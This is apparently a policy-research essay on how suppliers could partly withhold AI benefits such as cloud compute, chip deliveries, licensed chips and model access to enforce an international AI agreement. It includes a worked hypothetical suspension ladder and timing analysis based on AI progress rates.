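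The AU has tried talks as well. *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?*, an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies in Africa, reports that the AU's security council began informal meetings with the suspended governments in April 2023 and held its eighteenth round in February 2026. Some diplomats valued the chance to discuss obstacles frankly. But Mali and Burkina Faso postponed elections they had agreed with the AU, and their leaders wanted to discuss security instead. This weakens Portela's case for consultations, at least where the government does not want to leave power.

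Restored benefits are a weak measure of success, as the cases of Guinea and Gabon show. An AU charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore constitutional order. The coup leaders in both countries stood anyway, and the AU lifted its suspensions after the elections. Both cases would be successes under Portela's definition, although each man kept the power he had seized. ISS reports that Angola's president, who had just chaired the AU's assembly, warned against "whitewashing" coups through elections.

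### How to test gradual cuts

More cases alone are unlikely to settle the question. Suppose gradual suspensions succeed 70% of the time and sudden ones 50%. A researcher would need about 93 suspensions of each kind, or 186 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if the two groups were otherwise alike. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti had fewer than half that total from three decades of aid suspensions worldwide.

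A better dataset would cover every serious breach, including those the donor ignored and those it resolved by threatening a cut. It would record the size of each cut as a share of the government's revenue, the date of each step and any money the government received from other donors. Independent judges would decide whether the government had complied, without knowing whether the donor had resumed aid.

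The EU requires unanimity for full suspensions, so one member friendly to the target could force a partial cut for reasons unrelated to the target's willingness to reform. It might be useful to compare such cases with similar ones in which no member objected. Researchers would have to account for bilateral aid, because the member that blocks a full cut may also be sending the target its own money.

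Studying when governments make concessions could reveal more from fewer cases. If the steps of a ladder put pressure on a government, it should make more concessions in the weeks before a scheduled cut than at other times. This test compares each government with itself, so it matters less that the EU chose easy targets. The test requires cuts with fixed dates, which the EU has rarely set outside the Central African Republic and Fiji.

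## Which AI benefits can be cut in part

The European precedents mostly involve money, which a donor can divide however it likes. An AI agreement would offer more varied benefits. A supplier could cut some by a tenth within an hour but could never take back others.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the possible benefits into three forms. A country can receive the resources for developing AI: computing power (compute), skilled people, data and knowledge of how to train models. It can receive access to finished AI systems, remotely or by downloading a model. Or it can receive a share of the money AI earns. The report notes that suppliers could make these benefits conditional on safety rules, but it deals mainly with how to share them. The table below shows how a supplier could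 withdraw each benefit.

| Benefit | What the supplier can cut | Speed | Reversible? | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to models | Requests, model versions or customers | Minutes to days | Yes | Firms and public services that built products on the model |
| Cloud compute | Hours of chip time, or chips per job | Hours to days | Yes, if the supplier keeps the customer's data | Clients of the affected firms |
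| Discounts and subsidies | Any part of the discount | Next bill | Yes | People who can't afford the full price |
| Chip deliveries | Chips, or total processing power, per quarter | Next shipment, with a slow effect on capacity | Yes, but the delay remains | Chip makers and data centre builders |
| Ordinary chips already installed | Repairs and support | Months | Mostly | Everyone who shares the data centre |
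| Installed chips that need a licence to run | Chips, or types of computation | When the licence expires | Yes | Everyone who shares the data centre |
| Downloaded models, data and training methods | Future versions only | No effect on existing copies | Yes, for future versions | Researchers who rely on updates |
| Training and technical help | Places, visits or projects | Next course or visit | Partly, since a missed course may not run again | The individual trainees |
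| Revenue or profit shares | Any sum | Next payment | Yes, if the supplier holds the money in reserve | People served by the programmes it funds |

Money is the simplest of these to cut in part. If a state is due $40 million a quarter, a 25% cut withholds $10 million on the next payment date. The summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, mentions several possible sources of payments, including company pledges to give away profits above a threshold and a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A share of revenue would give the supplier a steadier benefit to withhold than a share of profit, which is worth nothing in a year when the company makes a loss. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that some leading developers were losing money.

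A discount is also easy to divide, but cutting it can hurt people who had no part in the breach. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in the poorest countries. If an agreement lowered the price there to $4, the supplier could withdraw a quarter of the discount by charging $8. Students and small businesses would pay the difference, while the government responsible for the breach might be barely affected.

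The benefits also depend on one another. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country gains little from advanced chips if it lacks people who can use them well. A supplier that stops technical help worth 5 a year may therefore leave compute worth 40 half idle. The parties need to value such benefits together, or a cut that looks small could exceed the ceiling for the breach.

### Controls on remote services

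Remote services are almost as divisible as money because the supplier keeps the hardware. Dennis and colleagues observe that access to cloud compute can be "granted, adjusted, or withdrawn as needed". Suppliers can adjust access with usage quotas, model tiers, customer lists and limits on large training jobs.

A usage quota caps how much a customer can use in a given period. In January 2025, for example, Google allowed 50 free requests a day to its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. Lowering a state's quota by 30% would achieve nothing if the state was using only 60% of it, so the supplier should calculate the cut from recent use. If the quota covers the whole country, the recipient's government decides who loses access, and the government may well supply its army before its hospitals.

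Model tiers let the supplier move a customer from its best model to an older or weaker one. This would probably affect routine translation very little, but difficult research or programming would change more for the worse. Moving a customer down a tier is therefore a reasonable first cut if the supplier wants to spare everyday services.

With customer and sector lists, the supplier can close a defence ministry's accounts and keep schools' accounts open. To do this, it must know who its customers are, and not all plans for AI agreements provide for that. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only two include identity checks by compute providers.

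A supplier can limit training without cutting off ordinary use, because building a large model needs far more compute at once than answering a typical user's requests. The supplier can cap the number of chips a customer may use together, or the total operations in one job. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 operations as an emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny of a training run. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10^17 operations a second at 40% of its top speed, so it would need almost eight years to reach that threshold. A cluster of 10,000 would need less than ten months. A cap of 1,000 chips per customer would therefore rule out the largest training runs but leave a hospital network plenty of capacity to run existing models.

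The parties would have to revise such a cap regularly. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that developers may need less compute over time to produce dangerous capabilities, so a cap that is strict enough today could later be too high.

### Two cuts to remote services

In 2025 Microsoft cut off part of a military customer's cloud services. On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an outside consultancy. The company said its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use.

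Microsoft's review found evidence to support parts of the report. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled specified subscriptions held by Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. The company acted under its contract with the ministry, without a government order.

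Microsoft looked at its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not read the customer's files. These records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. So a supplier can detect some forbidden uses from billing records. But Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian* had sources with information Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. A treaty that relied on billing records alone would probably miss many breaches.

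The cut may have done little to stop the surveillance. According to an excerpt from the *Guardian*'s report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not comment. The review gave the customer a fair hearing, but also several weeks to find another supplier. This is a strong reason for a treaty to bring all the main cloud providers into the same suspension.

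A US order in June 2026 affected more users than it covered. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the US government, citing national security, told the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On 12 June, Anthropic said it would disable both models for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the government's move disproportionate.

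Nationality was probably a poor basis for a partial cut. A provider normally knows a customer's billing address but not the citizenship of each employee who uses the account, and many foreign nationals live in the United States. Treaty drafters should divide users by something the provider already records, such as the account holder or the country of the contract. Otherwise a cut aimed at one group may affect everyone, including citizens of the supplying country.

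The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist (Dey, Dastin and Thomas 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). The order and the dispute may be unrelated, but a foreign government that depends on American models could reasonably worry about losing them in a dispute that has nothing to do with its own conduct.

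### Chip deliveries and export licences

A supplier can cut chip deliveries by any amount, but the recipient keeps the chips it already has. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and receives another 10,000 each quarter. If the supplier halves deliveries for a year, the state ends the year with 120,000 chips instead of 140,000, which reduces its compute by only 14%. The effect would be greater if the state had just begun to build data centres, or if the new chips were much faster than the old ones.

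Chips are nevertheless a strong source of leverage because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let states import the most advanced chips only if they complied with international safeguards. This condition has no intermediate levels, so a state that filed one report late might lose as much as a state that hid a data centre.

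Recent American export rules include finer distinctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced American chips for companies based in China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will supply these companies with a "significant" volume of compute, wherever the data centre is.

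The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single network count together. A treaty could use this unit to define a partial cut in cloud compute, for example by lowering a state's allowance from 12 million to 8 million.

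Access below the threshold can continue. So can commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government can't easily take back chips in a foreign data centre, so it threatens to stop future deliveries to influence how the operator uses the chips it already has.

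The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if exporters file the required reports. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it.

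These are unilateral controls rather than a suspension of treaty benefits, and they lack much of what a suspension ladder needs. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. But it does not say which would come first, how much evasion would trigger them or how a country could get them lifted.

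The rules have also changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew it. A government planning a data centre over several years might accept strict treaty conditions in return for terms that no single supplier country could rewrite.

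### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers have proposed chips that would need regular authorisation to keep working, so that a supplier could reduce a state's compute after delivery. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design.

1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, which can see the data and instructions going in and out.
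2. An agreed authority issues a digital licence with an expiry date. The licence may be needed for only some computations, such as those above a certain size.
3. The second processor checks the licence and blocks those computations if it has expired.
4. The authority renews the licence, changes its terms or lets it lapse.

The chips could also require a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and stop operating without it. The interval would be adjustable.

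For a partial suspension, the authority could decline to renew the licences of 30% of a state's chips, or renew them all but permit only small jobs. With three-month licences, a cut decided the day after renewal would have no effect for almost three months. Shorter licences would allow faster cuts, but a fault at the licensing authority could then stop the chips of states that had done nothing wrong.

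The enclosure could also be set to disable a chip permanently if somebody tampered with it. This would be useless as a step in a ladder, because it could not be reversed. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the tamper response is separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Parts of this technology already existed in 2025. Chip makers had begun to sell "confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip is using it and can verify some facts about the chip. The version then available for AI chips did not support jobs spread across several chips, such as large training runs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their full design is feasible, but they say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules.

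Koopmanschap and Barten found licensing built into chips in three of the eight proposals they reviewed, and switches that disable chips in four. Their preferred system needs neither. It would gather chips in data centres monitored by inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. As a last resort, the operator could cut the electricity to the whole site. That would work with ordinary chips, but it would completely cut off everyone who used the site. Older chips lack built-in security, and it is still unclear whether outside measurements can fully make up for this.

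Recipients have good reasons to refuse licensed chips even if the technology works. A state that buys them pays full price for chips that another government can stop. It may also fear that the supplier will use the licences as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute, or that the second processor will reveal what its scientists are doing. Clare and colleagues list such dependence among the main drawbacks of sharing AI benefits, at least for countries that want to control their own technology.

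Petrie and colleagues try to reduce these fears by making the design public and open to inspection. A group of states could also control the rules and change them only by agreement. A recipient in that group would be better protected, provided the supplier's allies could not outvote it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such political and legal objections out of their analysis, so their confidence in the technical measures is little evidence that states would accept them.

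### Protecting hospitals and other essential users

In 2007 each of Iran's nuclear projects had a stated objective, so the IAEA's staff could sort the projects by reading their objectives. A general-purpose AI model has no single objective. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' records, and a weapons laboratory might use the same kind of account to check engineering calculations.

The simplest solution is to protect certain users rather than certain uses. A supplier could verify a list of hospitals, water companies and emergency services before any dispute and keep their accounts open at every stage of a suspension. This works less well for institutions with several roles. A university may run both a children's clinic and a missile research group, and a military hospital treats patients but belongs to the army.

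The supplier could also protect a product, such as a narrow tool that reads X-rays or answers questions about medicines, while withdrawing the general model. Such a tool's medical purpose would be easier to show, but doctors who had used the general model for letters, translation and research would lose most of what they had.

Suppliers could also screen individual requests. This would distinguish purposes more precisely, but it would mean examining patients' records, which Microsoft's approach in 2025 was designed to avoid. Some requests would still be ambiguous, since a vaccine researcher and a weapons programme could both ask how a virus spreads. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their chips could confirm facts about a computation without revealing its contents, but a fact such as the size of a training run is much easier to confirm than the intention behind a question.

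A quota can limit the damage if someone uses a protected account for another purpose. Suppose a hospital group produces 20,000 summaries a day, each using 5,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure usage). It needs 100 million tokens a day, and the supplier might allow it 120 million. An agency that wanted to analyse a million phone calls a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would need 2 billion. The quota would therefore rule out mass surveillance on that scale, but a single dangerous answer might take only a few thousand tokens, so protected users would still need the same safety filters as everyone else.

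The American exemption for recommender systems shows that regulators are willing to protect a use as well as a user. But recommender systems are a fairly distinct commercial product, and "medical use of a general model" would be much harder to define. For compute, Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" as a possible baseline rule for their chips. If the parties could agree on which workloads to include, a hospital would not have to rely on the supplier's goodwill during a dispute.

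### The limit set by open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The developer can withhold the next version but can't withdraw the copies people already have. A state can use these copies if a supplier cuts its access to a closed model, which runs only on computers the supplier controls. This limits how much the state can lose.

The limit has become fairly tight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that tracks progress over time. On 3 December, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

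Suppose a supplier punishes a breach by moving a state from Fable 5.2 to an old model that scores 300. The old model scores 68 points lower, but the state can limit its loss to 31 points by switching to K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. Downgrading the state to any closed model that scores below 337 therefore gives the supplier no further leverage by this measure. The points do not translate directly into money, and switching takes time, but the parties should base the value of access on the 31-point loss.

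Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. The private tests may be the better guide to unfamiliar work, because developers can't train their models on the questions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that another index placed Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of all but one of its closed rivals in October. If a treaty relied on a single index, its parties could easily overvalue or undervalue access.

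Price would do little to stop a suspended state from switching from a closed model to K3.1 Pro. Willison lists K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through Moonshot's own service, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The state would not need to buy any chips, as long as Moonshot or another host would serve it.

Running the model independently takes more equipment. K3.1 Pro's predecessor, which has the same base, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. One copy could serve only a limited number of people, so a country replacing a national service would need many times more chips. Compute will therefore probably remain a stronger source of leverage than access to models.

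Suppliers have more control before they release a model's weights. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before publishing it. An agreement could require such precautions and also offer states early access to unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before any public model does, so early access would be harder for a state to replace than an ordinary subscription.

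The value of model access can also change suddenly. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it will shrink at once. If a supplier had chosen the size of a cut in October, the cut could have been much weaker a month later, even if the target state had done nothing.

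## A worked suspension ladder for an AI agreement

If one new open-weight model can weaken the effect of suspending benefits within a month, the parties to an AI agreement should settle the suspension steps, and the dates for revising them, before any dispute. The main proposals since 2025 cover how to detect breaches in detail, but offer much less on what a state should lose for a breach and how it could regain its benefits.

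### Breach in existing proposals

The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. In return, they could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

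A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for such replies, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter limit because AI changes quickly. If the dispute continued, an Executive Council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes.

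These measures are not graduated. Scher and colleagues do not specify how much hardware a state would lose, which measure should come first or how the state could regain its chips. Their draft is more precise about force. Except in emergencies, a government must try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans before it uses force. It must also publish the conditions under which it will stop, and keep to them.

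The Council would begin with the United States and China as its only members and would approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets a majority of a fifteen-member council approve such inspections. The draft would deny states outside the treaty any AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. That condition is binary, like the one in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

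The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025), has no graduated steps either. Public AI safety institutes would audit any model trained above a compute threshold, and governments would have to pause the model's development if the institutes judged its risks unacceptable. The paper rates trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives for joining, but its recommendations leave enforcement to the member states and do not provide for withdrawing those benefits after a breach.

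*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests some possible penalties: revoking the licences that let chips run, making chips disable themselves, and restricting trade. The nearest thing to a ladder is in an appendix to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which covers what inspectors should do when the evidence is unclear. The options become more severe in this order:

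1. The inspectors ask for clarification.
2. They investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely.
3. They use more intrusive methods, and may eventually read the developer's code.
4. In extreme cases, they demand that the state turn off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.
5. The enforcing governments impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The last option is meant to deter a state from hiding one large violation among many ambiguous small ones. Baker and colleagues do not say how large the penalties should be, because their subject is verification.

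Work from 2026 leaves much of this open. Koopmanschap and Barten compare technical measures but exclude the institutions that would penalise violations. Finke assumes that a breach might lead to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as under other treaties, and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals are still conceptual or in early negotiation, and that they depend on monitoring technology that is not yet good enough. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a "corporate death penalty" for firms and up to 20 years in prison for people. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, which would need their own rules for states.

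### An illustrative treaty

The ladder below is an illustration with hypothetical numbers. Four supplier governments provide a state with cloud compute, chips, technical help and access to frontier models. Every quarter, the state must declare each site with more computing power than 16 H100s and each training job above 10^22 operations. It may not run a training job above 10^24 operations. These thresholds come from Scher and colleagues.

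| Benefit | Amount | Yearly value | Protected part | Open to cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute | 4,000 H100s | 40 | 10, for hospitals, water and emergency services (1,000 chips) | 30 |
| Frontier models | 20 billion tokens a day | 20 | 6, for the same users (6 billion tokens) | 14 |
| Chip deliveries | 600 H100s a quarter | 30 | None | 30 |
| Technical help | 100 places a year | 10 | 4, for training in safety and security (40 places) | 6 |
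| Total | | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The values already account for what the state could get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. The ceilings come from the reactor fuel treaty: 5% of the open part for a minor breach, 50% for a serious one and 100% for a grave one. The maximum cuts are therefore 4, 40 and 80 respectively.

Three bodies share the decisions. A secretariat of technical staff checks declarations. A board of fifteen governments votes by simple majority. No member has a veto, and the accused state takes no part in the vote. A panel of three independent experts hears appeals.

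| | Late declaration | Refused inspection | Prohibited training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 7 days late | No access 24 hours after the board orders an inspection | Two independent kinds of evidence of a job above 10^24 operations |
| Who decides | Secretariat, under a fixed rule | Board | Secretariat for up to 30 days, then the board |
| Talks before the cut | 14 days | 14 days, with a freeze on new benefits | None, but talks start within 5 days |
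| Cut | 4: cloud quota falls to 3,600 chips | 30: deliveries stop. After 30 more days, 40: cloud quota also falls to 3,000 | 80: everything unprotected stops |
| Protected uses | All 20 continue | All 20 continue | All 20 continue, with limits on each account |
| Restoration test | A complete declaration that matches the suppliers' records | Full access, and a report that accounts for every chip | Three stages over a year |

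### The late declaration

The declaration is due on day 0 and doesn't arrive. On day 8 the secretariat sends a notice and offers help, since the officials responsible may lack data from a private company. Talks end on day 22 with nothing filed, and the cloud quota falls by 400 chips. The secretariat needs no vote because the trigger is a date, as it is for unpaid contributions to the IAEA.

Cloud compute is a good choice for the first cut because the suppliers can restore it within hours. The state files its declaration on day 35. The secretariat compares it with the suppliers' records of chips sold and cloud time used, and returns the 400 chips on day 40. Filing alone isn't enough, as Greece found with its emissions inventory.

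The state has lost benefits worth 4 a year for 18 days, a total of about 0.2. That is little more than a reminder, but it may be enough for a paperwork failure. The breach stays on the state's record for two years, and repeated delays would count as a serious breach.

### The refused inspection

On day 60, electricity records suggest that a site with 400 declared chips is running many more. The secretariat asks for an explanation within five days and gets an unconvincing one. The board orders an inspection on day 66, and the state refuses entry on day 67.

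The board doesn't know what is in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to handle such a refusal: a treaty can presume that the state is hiding a violation, or it can make the refusal itself a violation. The example uses the second, so the board can cut benefits without guessing what is inside and keep the larger cut for proof of a worse violation.

The state may have an innocent reason for refusing, such as military secrets on the same site. Scher and colleagues would let the inspected state help approve the inspectors, allow the inspectors to pass on only relevant information, and limit inspections to 20 a year in each country. Fourteen days should be enough to agree on similar terms here. The state may propose another form of access, but the inspectors must be able to count the chips and read the records of what ran on them.

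During the talks, the suppliers freeze all new benefits, much as the IAEA held back deliveries to Iran in 2007. They postpone chip shipments, start no new training courses, and don't let the cloud quota grow. They also limit each cloud training job to 200 chips. This limit also causes a loss, which the parties would need to value beforehand, though the example leaves it out.

The freeze must also cover evidence, so from day 67 the state must keep all its records. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state might store some sensitive records for only a few days to protect privacy. Routine deletion could then destroy evidence while diplomats talk.

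It still refuses on day 81, so the hold on deliveries becomes a suspension and 70% of the benefits remain. On day 111 the cloud quota falls to 3,000 chips, leaving 60%.

### The prohibited training job

The state admits inspectors on day 120, and they find 1,500 H100s and the logs of a job that used them all from day 50 to day 110. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would have completed about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide.

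The logs match the electricity records, so on day 125 the secretariat uses the urgent route to suspend all unprotected benefits. *If Anyone Builds It* would let its agency's director tighten certain technical limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The same useful rule applies to this suspension, which would lapse after 30 days without the board's approval. The board confirms it on day 135.

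| Day | Event | Share of benefits remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declaration due | 100% |
| 22 | First cut | 96% |
| 40 | Declaration accepted | 100% |
| 67 | Inspection refused | 100%, with new benefits on hold |
| 81 | Deliveries suspended | 70% |
| 111 | Cloud quota reduced | 60% |
| 125 | Prohibited job found | 20% |
| 155 at the earliest | First stage of restoration | 40% |
| 245 at the earliest | Second stage | 70% |
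| 490 at the earliest | Third stage | 100% |

The state regains model access and technical help first, once it hands over its records, gives the inspectors the trained model for testing, and puts the 1,500 chips under permanent monitoring. Cloud compute returns after 90 more days without a violation, provided the state has also submitted a complete quarterly declaration. Chip deliveries resume last, a year after the suspension, because the suppliers can't easily take chips back.

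The test does not require the state to prove that it has deleted the model, because a copy could fit on a few storage drives and no inspector could be sure that none remained. Monitoring the chips needed to run the model is more practical, but the state still keeps whatever its engineers learned.

Because the percentages are yearly rates, they make the early cuts look larger than they were. By day 125 the state had lost benefits worth only about 5, including deliveries on hold. If it valued the trained model at more than that, the small cuts could have deterred it only by convincing it that the later suspension would follow.

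### How long the talks can last

Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement allows 30 days to start consultations and 120 days to hold them. We can judge whether 150 days is too long by comparing it with the pace of AI progress. METR, a group that tests AI models, tracks this progress with a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

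METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, a ten-hour horizon would grow to about 26 hours in 150 days, or about 1.4 doublings. The IAEA Board's latest Iran case took almost fifteen months to go from the finding in June 2025 to the report to the UN in September 2026, which would be about four doublings.

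The doubling rate looks fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With that margin, the 150 days cover between 1.2 and 1.5 doublings. The time horizons were less certain than the doubling time.

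The trend is less certain to hold for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Even if the true doubling time were twice the trend's, a ten-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours during the talks.

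The time horizon shows how far the whole field moves in 150 days. The accused state's own gain from the delay depends more on its chips. In the example, 3,000 unprotected cloud chips could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about ten days if the suppliers didn't recognise the job as training. One or two chip deliveries would also arrive during the 150 days. Two would bring 1,200 chips, enough to pass the limit in another 24 days. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, so a state with enough chips could build one during the talks.

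| Rule | Days before a cut | Doublings at METR's rate | Chips delivered meanwhile | Largest cloud training job possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 96 limits | 150 | 1.4 | 600 to 1,200 | 1.6 × 10^25 operations |
| Article 96 limits with a freeze | 150 | 1.4 | None | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| One month of talks | 30 | 0.3 | Up to 600 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| Two weeks with a freeze | 14 | 0.1 | None | 1.0 × 10^23 |
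| Urgent route | 0 | 0 | None | None on unprotected accounts |

By this measure the freeze matters more than the length of the talks. With a 200-chip limit on each job, 150 days of talks allow a smaller training run than 30 days without a limit. For the limit to work, the suppliers would have to stop the state from combining several small jobs into one.

Talks can also be too short. A government may need more than five days to find out what a private data centre did, and a state that gets one rushed meeting will probably complain as Haiti did. A freeze lets the talks last long enough to settle honest mistakes. Two weeks of talks under a freeze seems a reasonable default, with an extension if the inspectors already have access.

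The urgent route is fastest, but whoever uses it acts before hearing the other side. It should therefore have a narrow trigger and an expiry date, and talks should follow soon after its use. The example requires two independent kinds of evidence. Without that requirement, the secretariat might have used the urgent route on day 60, when it had only an electricity reading.

None of these rules would have stopped the job in the example, because the state ran it on its own chips. The job passed 10^24 operations on day 69, two days after the state refused the inspectors. Even an immediate end to cloud access and deliveries would have left those 1,500 chips running. To stop them, the suppliers would have needed chips that require permission to run, or control of the site's electricity. Earlier detection of the undeclared chips could also have prevented much of the job, so extra money for inspectors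 might achieve more than suspending benefits faster.

### Cutting all compute at the first serious breach

Some would argue that the suppliers should have cut off all compute on day 67. Compute is interchangeable, so a partial cut falls on whatever the government values least. With the cloud quota reduced to 3,000 chips, the government can move its tax office and schools onto the cloud and keep its own chips for the prohibited job. Even if it had to run the job on the cloud, it would need only 1,500 of the 3,000 chips. Unless the suppliers removed more than 2,500 of the original 4,000, the government could make other users bear the whole cut.

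The harm may also be impossible to reverse. A missed fuel inventory can arrive later, but nobody can untrain a dangerous model once others have copied it. Scher and colleagues argue that the world must stop before anyone trains such a system, since afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as its training. They also worry that a state with existing chips could break out of the agreement before others can intervene. On this view, a supplier that waits to see whether a 30% cut works is putting everyone else at risk.

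The main reply is that the first evidence will often be wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 checks are of states running a prohibited job. At the error rates used earlier (80% of violations detected, 2% of compliant states wrongly accused), inspectors will raise 16 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. More than half of the total cuts would then hit compliant states. If every alarm needs a second, independent check with the same error rates, about 13 correct alarms and 0.4 false ones remain. The second check takes time and misses about three more violations, but it makes a severe response much easier to justify.

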